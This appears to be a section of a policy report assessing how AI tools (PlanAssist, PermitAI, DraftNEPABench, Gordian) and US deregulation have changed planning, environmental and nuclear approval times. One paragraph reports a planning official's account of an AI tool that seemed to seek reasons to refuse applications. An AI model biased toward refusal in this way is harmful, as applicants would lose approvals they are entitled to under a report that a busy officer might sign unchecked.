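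The indirect effect could be much larger. If assessment were an officer's whole job, cutting it by 58% would let the same officer handle 2.4 times as many applications, and England's queue would shrink. According to London Business News' *Why do London planning applications take so much longer*, England and Wales together are short of 2,660 planning officers, and 90% of planning authorities have fewer staff than they need. So four weeks is a plausible target for a tool that works as promised. MHCLG's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) names "near instant" decisions as the long-term goal for routine cases, but neighbours can still object and an officer always decides, so the ministry would have to change the rules as well as the software.

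Another of the ministry's AI projects shows how a saving on one task can mislead. The project tested AI that sorts public comments on councils' local plans, which set out what may be built where. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) calls the headline savings impressive but warns that they cover one part of a wider process. Some pilot councils needed two to three weeks to redact the comments, format the data and rerun the analysis until the output was usable.

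Extract is a tool that turns scanned planning records into map data. MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026) says that officers can spend up to two hours on one record and that the tool can do the same work in two minutes for some types of document. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the government team that built Extract, tested it on 413 documents, and its *Extract evaluation* reports that total time falls by 40% to 55%. The saving is smaller because people have to check and correct the drafts, about a third of which need more than minor edits. The evaluation concludes that Extract is "not suitable to be an automated solution".

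Extract supplies the data that automatic checks need, but it doesn't decide applications. England has roughly 190,000 to 240,000 documents of the three types it handles, including orders that protect trees and conservation areas, and only 20% to 25% of them are on the national data platform. A program can't check an extension against a tree order that exists only as a paper map. Applications have the same problem, and the government is consulting on a mandatory data format that would cover around 97% of application types. Landlord Knowledge's *Government consults on planning application data standard* (2026) reports that ministers want the format in force by mid-2027.

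AI can also introduce its own bias into decisions that require judgement. *AI planning tool had 'personality' bent on rejecting applications* (Osley, 2026) reports that Mike Kiely, chair of the Planning Officers Society, told a London Assembly committee about a tool from a company bidding for the government's planning contract. After three or four applications, Kiely thought it was looking for reasons to refuse permission. He did not suggest that the tool was PlanAssist, and a few cases are weak evidence about any tool. But such a bias would be hard to spot in a single report, and an officer short of time might well sign it.

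Judging PlanAssist reliably will require a better measure of speed than the one usually quoted in England. Councils reported deciding 91% of major applications on time in the first quarter of 2026, but they decided only 19% within the legal limit of 13 weeks. The rest of the 91% counted as on time because the applicant had agreed to a later date. For minor applications, the figures were 87% and 38%. If the number of late cases falls after councils adopt AI, someone should check whether decisions came sooner or applicants agreed to later dates.

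PlanAssist is now expanding to 12 more councils for a 12-month trial on real cases, but other changes will make its effect on speed harder to measure. On 31 October 2026, the day Google DeepMind published its results, a new rule took effect that sends many more applications to officers instead of committees of councillors. *The New NPPF Has Teeth* (2026), an article by the law firm Lester Aldridge, describes the rule as a significant change in procedure. The government says it has also hired 420 planners. If decisions in the trial councils speed up, the useful comparison will be with similar councils that had the new rule but not the tool.

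### Louisiana's six-day clearances

One of the most striking cuts in approval time owes little to AI. Louisiana is using federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme to bring broadband to homes and businesses. Each project needs environmental clearance from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency. In September 2026 the state's broadband office, ConnectLA, reported that providers were getting clearance in an average of six days, against an expected 30. *New Senate-Passed Permitting Bill Would Accelerate Changes Begun by NTIA and FCC* (Saxena, 2026) explains how the time was cut.

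The state prepares the environmental analysis and NTIA makes the decision. ConnectLA and its consultants assemble every provider's route maps and records in one format, so that federal reviewers know where to find each document. States can also draw on existing regional environmental studies for FirstNet, the national communications network for emergency services. Jim Voitier, a consultant to ConnectLA, advises using those studies to decide which parts of a route need a closer look. Switching on an unused fibre in an existing cable requires no digging, so reviewers can focus on the stretches where new cable would run through undisturbed ground.

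The same sorting makes instant permits possible. The earlier studies settle most of the questions in advance, a common format makes the rest quick to find, and reviewers spend their time where something might be wrong. In Saxena's account, only applicants use AI, and it sometimes causes trouble. Some providers plan their routes with AI tools, which work faster but occasionally move a stretch of cable from poles to underground. When the map and the construction plan disagree, reviewers send the submission back.

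The six days are the state's own figure, and the 30 days are an expectation, so there is no comparison group of similar projects that went through the ordinary process. The six days also seem to cover only the federal review. ConnectLA must assemble its records before that review, and AT&T Louisiana began designing its first project only after clearance. Providers must then get local permits and give each parish, Louisiana's equivalent of a county, 30 days' written notice before they start building. Clearance also did not begin quickly everywhere. The first batch, in April 2026, covered about 5,000 of the state's roughly 127,000 locations, or 4%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana Clears First Batch of NEPA Approvals for BEAD* (2026).

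Even so, the case is useful evidence about where delay comes from. Louisiana achieved a five-fold cut in one review mainly by reusing old work and organising the new work well, and that cut is larger than those promised for most of the AI tools above. AI could help other states do the same by finding relevant passages in old studies or converting maps to the common format. It would help less in a state where each provider files its own way and there are no earlier studies to rely on.

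### How many approvals could be instant?

No single dataset covers approvals of every kind, so the best estimates come from particular types of permit. Rooftop solar in the US is close to an ideal case, with a national code, simple data and usually nobody with a right to object. Yet the instant-approval system SolarAPP+ handled only about 43% of solar permits in participating local authorities in both 2023 and 2024. In places that had launched it before 2023, the share rose from 36% to 57% over that year. Some authorities passed 80%. A mature system might therefore handle most solar permits instantly, except for unusual installations and contractors who prefer the old process.

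The estimate for English planning, where officials have more discretion, is rougher. Councils receive about 350,000 applications a year, and nearly 70% concern people's homes. Google DeepMind says officers approved more than 70% of PlanAssist's draft reports without changes. If both shares held across the country, officers would sign an unedited draft for about half of all applications.

That half is a generous estimate of what could become instant. The 70% figure comes from three councils, and an officer who leaves a draft unedited may still have visited the site or read a neighbour's letter before signing it. Some of the unedited drafts may also recommend refusal, the kind of decision that most needs a person. Under the government's present policy, PlanAssist decides no English planning applications by itself.

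## How much has AI shortened environmental and nuclear reviews?

An environmental impact statement (EIS) or a reactor licence can take specialists years. Much of the work is finding, comparing and writing documents, which current AI does well, so federal agencies and their contractors expect a lot from it. Most of the savings they have reported so far are for single tasks, and many are estimates by people who tried a tool.

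### PermitAI, from old reviews to a new draft

PermitAI, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory project, provides one set of tools for most of the paperwork in National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) reviews. It began in 2023 as a Department of Energy pilot to collect the department's past decisions in one place.

The tools depend on a collection of past reviews called the NEPA Text Corpus, or NEPATEC. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, version 3.0 holds 188,000 documents, up from 26,000 in the first version. Earlier versions held only text, and the new one adds more than 630,000 map images. Each document has standard labels so that software can compare similar projects.

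An official reviewing a power line across federal land can use SearchNEPA to find reviews of earlier power lines in the same state, and ask ChatNEPA, a chatbot, what they concluded. WriteNEPA then creates a template for the new document and fills it in from sources chosen in advance. It can check the draft against current facts through NEPA-MCP, a toolkit that links AI programs to 23 live government data services on subjects such as water, wildlife habitat and legal jurisdiction. CommentNEPA sorts public comments by subject, and EngageNEPA lists meetings and open comment periods for people outside the agency.

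Most of these tools are still being tested. PNNL counts about 750 testers for PermitAI, up from 20 at the start, and is looking for commercial partners or funding to develop the tools further. PermitAI can't be the reason impact statements finished in 2024 took less time than those finished in 2019, because in 2024 the project was only a year old and had few testers.

### What DraftNEPABench measured

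The most careful test of AI drafting in this field is *DraftNEPABench*, a benchmark by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues from the laboratory and OpenAI. Nineteen specialists experienced in drafting impact statements chose 102 sections, or parts of sections, from published statements by 19 agencies. For each one, they wrote instructions, listed the reference documents and set the grading criteria. The AI wrote the section from those references, and graders compared its draft with the published text, which averaged about 1,270 words.

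The team tested three coding agents running on models from 2025. These programs are built to write software, but they can also open and search files and revise their own work. Each agent wrote every section five times, and language models scored every draft from 1 to 5. For 25 of the sections, the specialists also scored each agent's best draft.

| Agent | Average minutes per draft | Overall mark from AI judges | Accuracy mark from AI judges | Overall mark from specialists |
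|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 12.4 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 7.7 | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 13.7 | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 |

On this scale, a 3 is a partly correct draft with moderate omissions, and a 4 is mostly correct. Specialists thought some of Claude Code's drafts were at least as good as the published text. Some of Codex's drafts needed more work than writing the section without AI. The agents did best on simple descriptive sections such as air quality, and were less reliable on sections that combined data from several places. The specialists' marks somewhat overstate the quality of a typical draft, because the specialists saw only the draft that AI judges had rated best out of five.

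Acharya and colleagues timed the agents but not the people. For human time, OpenAI (2026) reports the 19 experts' estimate that coding agents could save as much as 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. An agent produces a draft in about ten minutes, so experts who expect to save 15% at most must still expect to spend most of their usual time, probably on checking and correcting.

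The true saving could be larger or smaller. OpenAI's post concerns its own agent, Codex, which got the lowest marks from the specialists, and Acharya and colleagues note that more capable models have come out since. But each agent in the test received the right references and detailed instructions, which someone has to assemble first in a real review. OpenAI also warns that models may not flag incomplete or outdated sources unless told to.

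Even the full 15% cut in drafting time would save the applicant only about 1.8 months on a typical 26-month EIS, assuming drafting fills half the time outside the 45-day comment period. For a project that needs an EIS, the comment period and the 30-day wait after the final statement alone last nearly eleven weeks, yet OpenAI expects approval times for federally reviewed infrastructure to fall over time "from months to weeks".

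### The claims of 50% and 94%

PNNL's slides advertise much larger gains for other PermitAI tools, up to 50% for federal experts, and give separate figures for searching and for comments.

| Task | Claimed saving | Basis of the claim | What the laboratory has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching past reviews | About 50% | Feedback from beta testers | Testers and page visits |
| Sorting public comments | 94% of the time, on average | Feedback from beta testers | Agreement with experts on 1,616 letters |
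| Drafting sections | Up to about 15% | Judgement of 19 experts | Quality of drafts and agents' running time |

The slides list the first two figures among the feedback from beta testing, next to remarks such as "Easy to navigate and use", and describe no timed comparison. A search across 140,000 documents from many agencies could plausibly take half as long as hunting through separate archives. The testers' 50% and the experts' 15% could both be right if looking things up makes up less than a third of the work of drafting. The earlier *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tested how well models answered questions about impact statements, not how much time they saved, so it doesn't help settle whether these figures are right.

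### Sorting public comments

Sorting comments looks like an ideal job for AI. Thousands of letters may arrive, and staff must find the substantive points in each one, group them by subject and write responses. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025), in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, describe how CommentNEPA does the first part:

1. It summarises each letter.
2. It lists the concerns in the letter and attaches quotations to each, and ordinary software confirms that every quotation really appears in the letter.
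3. It assigns each concern to one or more subject categories, following the agency's own guidance.
4. It summarises each category, with citations to the letters.

The system records every instruction, input and output in a database so that an expert can trace a summary back to its source. Experts can also rate a sample of the outputs. A second routine learns to predict those ratings, and the system uses the predictions to choose better instructions for the next batch, so a few expert ratings can guide thousands of machine judgements.

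Raab and colleagues, who work at the laboratory, then ran the tool on 1,616 letters from four past reviews that experts had sorted by hand. The experts had also marked 74% of the sentences that CommentNEPA quoted, but the tool quoted only 23% of all the sentences that the experts had marked. It found about half of the categories that the experts had assigned to a letter, and about 38% of the categories it assigned matched theirs.

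Part of this gap is harmless. CommentNEPA looks for the quotations that best support a concern, while experts often mark whole passages. The experts also disagree with one another, partly over how much text to put in one comment, and the team tested the system without the expert feedback it is designed to use. More worryingly, the tool quoted a smaller share of the relevant sentences as the letters got longer. Raab and colleagues leave open whether it loses critical information there. Long letters often come from lawyers, and an agency that overlooks a point in one could later lose a lawsuit over it.

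The study did not measure how much time experts saved, so it can't confirm the 94%. PNNL's slides also place the saving in the stage before agencies respond to comments. If staff spent one month sorting comments and three months responding, cutting the sorting time by 94% would shorten the total by about a quarter. Agencies will also have more to sort if AI helps the public write more letters.

The British government has a similar tool, Consult, for responses to its own consultations. The closest British evidence on elapsed time comes from the English councils' trials on local plan comments, in which some councils spent weeks getting usable results.

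### Simple tools at three agencies

Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that the White House's Federal Permitting Improvement Steering Council (Permitting Council) is spending about $14 million on AI tools at three agencies. The tools are designed not to use AI's full reasoning abilities.

| Agency | What the money buys | Expected saving |
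|---|---|---|
| Army Corps of Engineers ($7.1 million) | One system for environmental reviews that automates routine steps | More than 42,000 staff hours a year, or about 21 full-time jobs |
| Coast Guard ($4.8 million) | A new online application for bridge permits, with automatic filing of documents and map data | Hundreds of hours for applicants and their consultants |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration ($2.8 million) | Help in choosing the right level of review, and drafts of the standard parts of an environmental assessment | 3 to 60 days per assessment, and up to half the cost |

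These are forecasts, which Emily Domenech, the council's executive director, passed on in an interview. Only the telecommunications agency's figure is in days that an applicant would notice. The hours saved at the Corps could still matter a good deal, since its officials often blame late reviews on their workload. Saving the equivalent of 21 people's time could shorten the queue if the Corps keeps the staff and new applications don't take up the time saved.

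Domenech herself says that much of the work is "not that complicated", such as replacing PDF applications with digital forms, which the government could have done a decade ago. Coast Guard staff copy information by hand from the applicant's form, which takes time and causes errors. If bridge permits speed up, much of the improvement will come from a better form. Similarly, the telecommunications agency's quick broadband clearances in Louisiana owed little to AI.

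### Objections to drafting from old reviews

The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, an environmental group, raised several objections in response to a laboratory webinar on PermitAI, though it welcomes easier searching and a public tool for finding comment periods. It worries most that old reviews contain outdated assumptions and superficial treatment of subjects such as tribal consultation and cumulative damage, and that AI trained to rely on them would repeat old mistakes faster. The webinar's presenters acknowledged that PermitAI does not track whether a past review went to court, whether a judge found it inadequate, or whether its information is out of date.

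E-Enterprise for the Environment gives the example of a state office with 300 late permits, where staff built a library from wording that nobody had challenged. Officials can't filter for unchallenged wording within PermitAI, so they may copy a paragraph that a court has already rejected. The agency would then lose the time it saved in drafting to another challenge.

The group also argues that comments are more than data to process, because they are one of the few ways local residents and tribes can address a federal decision directly. It asks agencies to disclose when they use AI and to keep experts responsible for legal and scientific judgements.

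Agencies and developers reply that people stay in charge. Anurag Acharya, who led the benchmark, says in Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) that the systems "still require human oversight". Domenech told Bloomberg Government that she doesn't fear more lawsuits over AI-made decisions, because the tools replace mundane copying and officials still review and authorise permits.

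That reply addresses the objection that a machine decides, but not the quality of the old text. A reviewer under time pressure may still trust a fluent paragraph with a citation. The live data in NEPA-MCP would help with outdated facts, such as an old habitat map. Labelling the reviews that courts have rejected would help more, and seems manageable for a project with more than 100 contributors.

### Writing a reactor application in a day

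In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, had written a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day, a job that typically takes a team four to six weeks.

Gordian converted the department's preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and listed the information that was missing. The department can authorise a demonstration reactor under its own rules, but a company that wants to sell power from the same design needs an NRC licence, and the NRC requires the evidence in a different form.

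Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the document was only one chapter of an application, and that a specialist judged it to be about what one would expect of "Revision 0", a first version that later revisions will correct. The preliminary source documents were incomplete, so the chapter was too. Gordian also had trouble telling a safety limit, which a reactor must never exceed, from an operating range, within which it normally runs, and a regulator could hardly accept that mistake.

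AI clearly caused the gain here, because the test changed nothing else, but the size of the gain is less certain. The usual time of four to six weeks is the department's estimate, and the one day covers generating the text but not the expert's review. If checking and correcting the chapter took two more weeks, the whole job would be about two to three times as fast, which is still a large saving for an applicant.

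In Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026), Jackson Harter, an Idaho National Laboratory engineer who uses such tools, says that AI can get a document "between 70 and 90%" of the way, after which an expert has to examine it and take responsibility. In a University of Wyoming project, a language model will run established simulations of heat in nuclear fuel, pass data between them and catch common errors. Faster simulation would shorten a review more than faster writing would, according to the estimates in the agent-to-agent licensing model.

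### Why the NRC's reviews got shorter

The NRC has cut its review times, and one of its officials credits AI. According to Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer, said in June that the technology was shortening reviews. The commission's own record points mostly to other causes. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensing Efficiencies*, a web page last updated in December 2025, compares planned and actual safety reviews:

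| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Staff and other resources, below estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor, construction permit | 22 | 21 | 13% |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant, safety review | 14 | 10 | 29% |
| NuScale US460, design approval | 24 | 22 | 8% |
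| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% |

The largest cut, nine months, was for the reactor that TerraPower, founded by Bill Gates, is building in Wyoming. AI can have played only a small part in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's side of that review. The commission's slides date its first internal AI tool, a chatbot called SimplifAI, to 2025, and FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) gives the month as August. The review was over by mid-December, so staff could have used the chatbot for about four of the review's 18 months.

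TerraPower may have used AI to prepare its documents. Gates said during a site visit in October 2026 that the company uses it to check designs and help with paperwork, including NRC permits. But he said this well after the safety review had ended, and faster work by the applicant would explain only part of a shorter review.

The Kemmerer review took a third less time than planned but, as the last column of the table shows, used only 11% fewer resources. If AI had done much of the reading and writing, resource use should have fallen further. Staff seem instead to have done nearly the same amount of work with less waiting, as one would expect when an agency gives a case priority. In Hermes 2, the work fell by 43%. The commission attributes savings there to reusing environmental information from its review of Hermes 1, a similar reactor by the same company.

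A planned schedule is also a poor baseline, because an agency can easily beat a generous one. The commission still expects reviews to get shorter. In May 2025 it adopted review periods of 12 and 18 months to match an executive order, one of a series. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) links the commission's changes to that series and to a 2024 law. The commission then set initial schedules of 17 and 18 months for two more construction permits.

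To meet such deadlines, the commission's staff now write a draft safety evaluation early in the review, and an expert advisory committee looks only at novel issues. In fuel licensing, 36 process changes helped to raise the share of actions finished on time from 85% to 95% in five years. The largest single saving on the list would not require AI. It would come from a planned generic environmental study for new reactors, which later applications could rely on, saving up to 40% of the staff's effort on each one, or about 6,000 hours. *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025), by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants more nuclear power built, says that the commission has shortened reviews without changing their substance.

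The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page lists AI as work in progress, including a pilot on an application for a new enrichment plant and help with finding precedents and comparing documents. *Efficiency in Action*, the commission's slides from a March 2026 conference, lists AI as one of seven ways to speed up licensing. That month, Sall told FedScoop that the commission was taking "small steps" and that most uses were still pilots. Her claim in June may be right about steps in newer reviews, such as checking whether an application is complete enough to accept, which the commission planned to support with AI in 2026, but it can't explain gains the commission had already made by December 2025.

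The commission has also set modest aims for saving working time in the next stage. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports from a September 2026 workshop, where Caroline Carusone, the commission's chief AI officer, said she hoped to hear a year later that an inspector had spent less time on administration or that a reviewer had found information faster.

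In October 2026 the commission went further with a rule that lets applicants reuse analysis and test data from reactor programmes at the Departments of Energy and Defense, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The rule complements Gordian, since it lets applicants use the old evidence and AI can put that evidence into the new format. If licensing then speeds up, it will be hard to separate the effect of the rule from that of the AI tool, although the tool would save little if the commission made applicants produce the evidence again.

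Opponents of the rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear it could bypass independent civilian oversight, because military data may be secret and the other departments may accept different risks. The commission says it will still review every application independently, and it added a passage to the rule confirming that safety standards stay the same.

Staff losses work against faster reviews. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is losing people faster than usual, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who left were the most senior and experienced. Nicholas Buggs, one of the commission's technology officials, says in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* that specialists are "always validating" what the AI produces. The commission will need experienced reviewers for that work, but the White House's 2027 budget proposes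 cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

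## What did the deregulation of 2024 to 2026 change, and what part did AI play?

Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, judges, the president and Congress rewrote much of the procedure that agencies hoped to speed up with AI, and AI played little part in those changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shortened its reviews mainly by changing its procedures, under pressure from the president, and other agencies did the same.

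A government can cut delay by law in four ways, and the United States used them all.

| Way of cutting delay | Main American case | What it shortens |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a step | The Council on Environmental Quality withdraws its NEPA regulations (February 2025, final in January 2026) | Fixed waits, and the work that goes with them |
| Exempt a class of cases | New categorical exclusions, and a narrower definition of what needs a NEPA review | The whole review, for cases in the class |
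| Set a deadline | 28-day impact statements at the Interior Department (April 2025) and 18-month reactor reviews (May 2025) | Whatever the agency decides to do first, or do less of |
| Limit lawsuits | The Supreme Court's *Seven County* decision (May 2025) | Challenge time, and work done for fear of a lawsuit |

A later president can undo an executive order or an agency's procedures, but Congress made many of the changes harder to undo by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to *House passes BAAJA, locking in Trump's attacks on public lands* (Groetzinger, 2026), a statement from a campaign group that opposed the act. President Trump signed it on 3 December, the date of the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and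 Jobs Act into Law* (2026).

CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* calls the law the biggest overhaul of permitting in decades. Labour unions, the clean energy industry and fossil fuel groups supported it. Many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, as did most Democrats in Congress.

The law is too new to have shortened any review. Descriptions of it also differ because senators changed the text before it became law. It had 417 pages when they announced it in September. KUNC's *New federal permitting law will have environmental consequences in Colorado* (2026), a local radio station's report, says it had nearly 500 when it was signed.

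### Removing steps from environmental reviews

For almost half a century, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) set the rules that federal agencies followed in their NEPA reviews. The rules rested on a 1977 order from President Carter. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that NEPA itself gave CEQ no power to make binding rules (legal guide to the bill, National Law Review, 2026).

Trump revoked Carter's order on 20 January 2025. CEQ published an interim rule withdrawing all its NEPA regulations 36 days later and made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

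CEQ's regulations had required agencies to hold a 45-day public comment period on a draft environmental impact statement (EIS), the one part of a typical 26-month EIS that no tool could shorten. NEPA doesn't mention drafts, so CEQ could withdraw the requirement. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and CEQ lists more than two dozen documents in which agencies revised theirs, most of them in mid-2025. An agency can still ask for comments on a draft.

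As introduced, BAAJA left comments on drafts optional. It kept public comment at the start of a review, when the agency announces the study, and capped that period at 75 days. It also added a requirement that applicants submit a record of up to 20 pages on how they had consulted communities and tribes.

Dropping the 45-day wait for comments would by itself shorten a 26-month process by only about 6%. Avoiding the work that follows the comments would save more time. For Caltrans's road projects in California, the median time to a final EIS is about 31 months longer than the median time to a draft, and some of those months went to answering comments and redoing analysis. An agency that never asks for comments on a draft would avoid much of that work and have less use for AI tools that sort comments.

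Another provision of the bill as introduced would shorten queues without software. Permits for discharging pollutants into water would last ten years instead of five, so an office that handles them would receive about half as many renewals. That is a bigger cut in workload than most of the AI tools have achieved so far.

But frequent rule changes also make more work for staff. Between 1978 and 2020, CEQ amended one provision of its regulations and corrected some typographical errors. It then revised the regulations in 2020, 2022 and 2024 before withdrawing them in 2025, and staff had to learn each version. The AI tools that draft environmental reviews also work from old statements. Agencies wrote most of these to satisfy rules that no longer exist, so a draft that imitates them may include sections that are no longer required.

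### Exempting classes of projects

Exempting a project from detailed NEPA review can save far more time than shortening one step of the review, because the project skips all of it. An agency can exempt a project by putting it in a categorical exclusion, or the law can define the project as something other than a "major federal action", in which case NEPA doesn't apply at all.

*BAAJA and NEPA* (Johansson, 2026), based partly on a Congressional Research Service analysis, lists some natural gas pipeline work, geothermal tests and small infrastructure repairs costing less than $10 million among BAAJA's new exclusions. The introduced text also exempted Army Corps of Engineers water projects costing less than $50 million from NEPA, and required CEQ to keep a master list of exclusions so that agencies could use one another's.

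A project that would have needed an EIS could in principle save two years this way. But the exempted projects are mostly small, and many would have needed only an environmental assessment or less. Johansson also points out that an exclusion does not approve the project, which may still need other permits.

Broadband shows how uneven the gains can be. BAAJA exempts cable connections to homes and businesses from NEPA if they run along a route that an agency has already studied. In Louisiana, federal clearance for such projects was already taking six days on average, so the exemption can save about a week there. A less prominent provision may save more time by ending historic preservation reviews for most broadband projects that receive federal money but need no federal permit. Jill Springer, who used to run environmental reviews at the National Telecommunications and Information Administration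 (NTIA), told Saxena that historic preservation and endangered species consultations can take the longest on a fibre project.

A cable that crosses federal land will still need review, and wireless and satellite projects get no exemption. If many grant-funded projects no longer need a review, the AI tool NTIA is buying to help with its assessments will save fewer days than the agency expected.

### Setting deadlines

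The shortest deadlines came in April 2025, when the Department of the Interior announced emergency procedures for energy and mineral projects on federal land. It gave its staff about 14 days for an environmental assessment and about 28 days for an environmental impact statement. The procedures cover oil, gas, coal, uranium and geothermal projects, among others, but not wind or solar. In May 2025 the department approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day assessment.

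The median statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, so 28 days is about 29 times as fast. No AI tool has sped up environmental reviews by nearly that much. Much of the difference must come from doing less work, because a team can't survey a year of animal migration in four weeks, however quickly it writes. Prioritizing one project over all the others also helps, but an agency can't do that for every project.

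Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, set a milder limit for reactor reviews. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. To enforce these deadlines, it called for caps on the hourly fees that the commission can recover from applicants, so a review that overruns costs the commission money.

BAAJA adds to the one-year and two-year NEPA limits of 2023 by setting deadlines for most steps within a review and for the permit decision that follows. In most cases, agencies will have 120 days to decide after completing a review, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. Johansson reports a one-year limit for permits that need neither an assessment nor an EIS. The year starts when the application is complete, so a dispute about completeness could still delay a project.

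Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a critical legal memo on the October text, describes two of the law's unusual penalties. Senior career officials who supervise a late review must spend at least half of their working week fixing the problem, and the agency head may not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until it is fixed. The secretary of defense is exempt. Bookbinder doubts that these penalties are constitutional. Applicants can also sue over a missed deadline, as they already could under a narrower provision that the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* describes. Under the new law, they may sometimes receive damages.

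It's hard to say how well such deadlines work. Most of the statements finished in 2024 took longer than the limit set in 2023, but many of those reviews had begun before the limit existed. On-time figures can also mislead, as they do in England, where many applicants agree to later dates. The same could happen with NEPA deadlines, because applicants may hesitate to object when the office deciding their case wants an extension. An agency under pressure could also meet a deadline by rejecting a project, because the law requires a decision rather than an approval.

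### Do agencies have the staff to meet the deadlines?

The main objection to the new deadlines is that agencies lack people. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argues that Congress has to pay for more staff if it wants faster permits. Under the law, an agency can excuse a missed deadline by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that there was a natural disaster, a national emergency or a government shutdown of more than two weeks. A shortage of staff or money doesn't count. The federation also questions how much the deadlines can achieve, because NEPA covers only a fraction of projects. A solar farm built on private land with private money doesn't need a NEPA review if it requires only state and local approvals.

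The Environmental Protection Agency's staffing formula shows how a deadline affects an understaffed office. In the agency's example, two employees handle 300 applications a year at 14 hours each. If one of them leaves, the other can handle about 149, and the remaining 151 join the queue. To decide all 300 on time, the remaining employee would have to spend about seven hours on each instead of 14, so either a tool would have to do the rest of the work or the employee would have to check less.

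The evidence so far suggests that AI will provide only some of the missing hours. Specialists in environmental reviews expect coding agents to save up to about 15% of drafting time. Even if all 14 hours were drafting, that would cut them to 11.9 and let the employee handle about 175 applications, which would still leave the office far short.

The penalties in BAAJA could delay other applicants, because when a review runs late, the agency has to move senior staff onto it from other cases. The move could help if officials had been neglecting the late case for no good reason. But where the whole office is overloaded, as many of the explanations that agencies sent to CEQ suggest, it mostly shifts the delay from one applicant to another.

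AI's clearest role in the new law is long-term. The text as introduced directed CEQ to write data standards, so that agencies describe projects and environmental effects in the same format, and to develop shared software and a public portal for applications. The stated aims include making automation easier. This is sensible because instant solar permits depend on typed data in a known format, which few environmental reviews have. But the benefits will probably take years to arrive, and the deadlines apply much sooner.

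### Limiting lawsuits

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided on 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court reviewed the EIS for a railway that would carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The court rejected opponents' argument that the agency should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would bring. The construction magazine ENR summarises the ruling as limiting NEPA reviews to a project's direct impacts, not related effects upstream or downstream.

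The court also told judges to give "substantial deference" to an agency's reasonable choices about what an EIS covers and in how much detail. This could shorten even reviews that never go to court. The justices thought agencies afraid of losing lawsuits had been taking more time and writing ever longer statements. If judges now accept shorter ones, agencies have less reason to study every remote effect. The ruling has reduced the need for long documents while AI is making them easier to write.

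BAAJA writes this deference into law and adds limits on lawsuits. Opponents used to have six years to challenge a NEPA review and now have 150 days. They must go straight to a federal appeals court, which removes one level of litigation. They must show "direct harm" and can sue only over issues they raised themselves during the review.

The 150-day limit for filing suit may matter less than it seems. Bookbinder considers the law a threat to democracy, but he thinks 150 days is more than enough for anyone who took part in the review, because plaintiffs already try to file as soon as possible. But people who learn of a project late or did not comment will lose out.

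The larger change limits what a court can do when opponents win. Under the October text that Bookbinder analyses, a court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back to the agency for correction, and the project's permit stays in force in the meantime. Nor can the court halt work over a NEPA error before it rules. A NEPA lawsuit can therefore still take years without holding up the project. If the workshop's discharge permit had worked this way, the owner could have started on day 85, when the agency issued it, instead of waiting 15 more days to see whether anyone appealed.

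Part of that change had already happened. Bookbinder notes that judges had become reluctant to cancel permits over poor reviews, since the agency would usually reach the same decision after more paperwork. He thinks agencies will now put minimal effort into the reviews, because a bad one no longer endangers the project.

The law also limits later governments' power to revoke or change a permit already in effect, which gives investors more certainty. Heidi McIntosh, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, told KUNC that this would protect permits even when the original decision was unlawful. But Contractor's account of the version that passed the House lists exceptions for fraud, violations of law and immediate threats to health, safety or the environment. How much protection those exceptions give will depend on how courts read them.

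### Can AI write the rules faster?

AI plays a more direct part in plans to write and repeal regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation wanted to draft rules with its own version of Google's Gemini model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. The goal was to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

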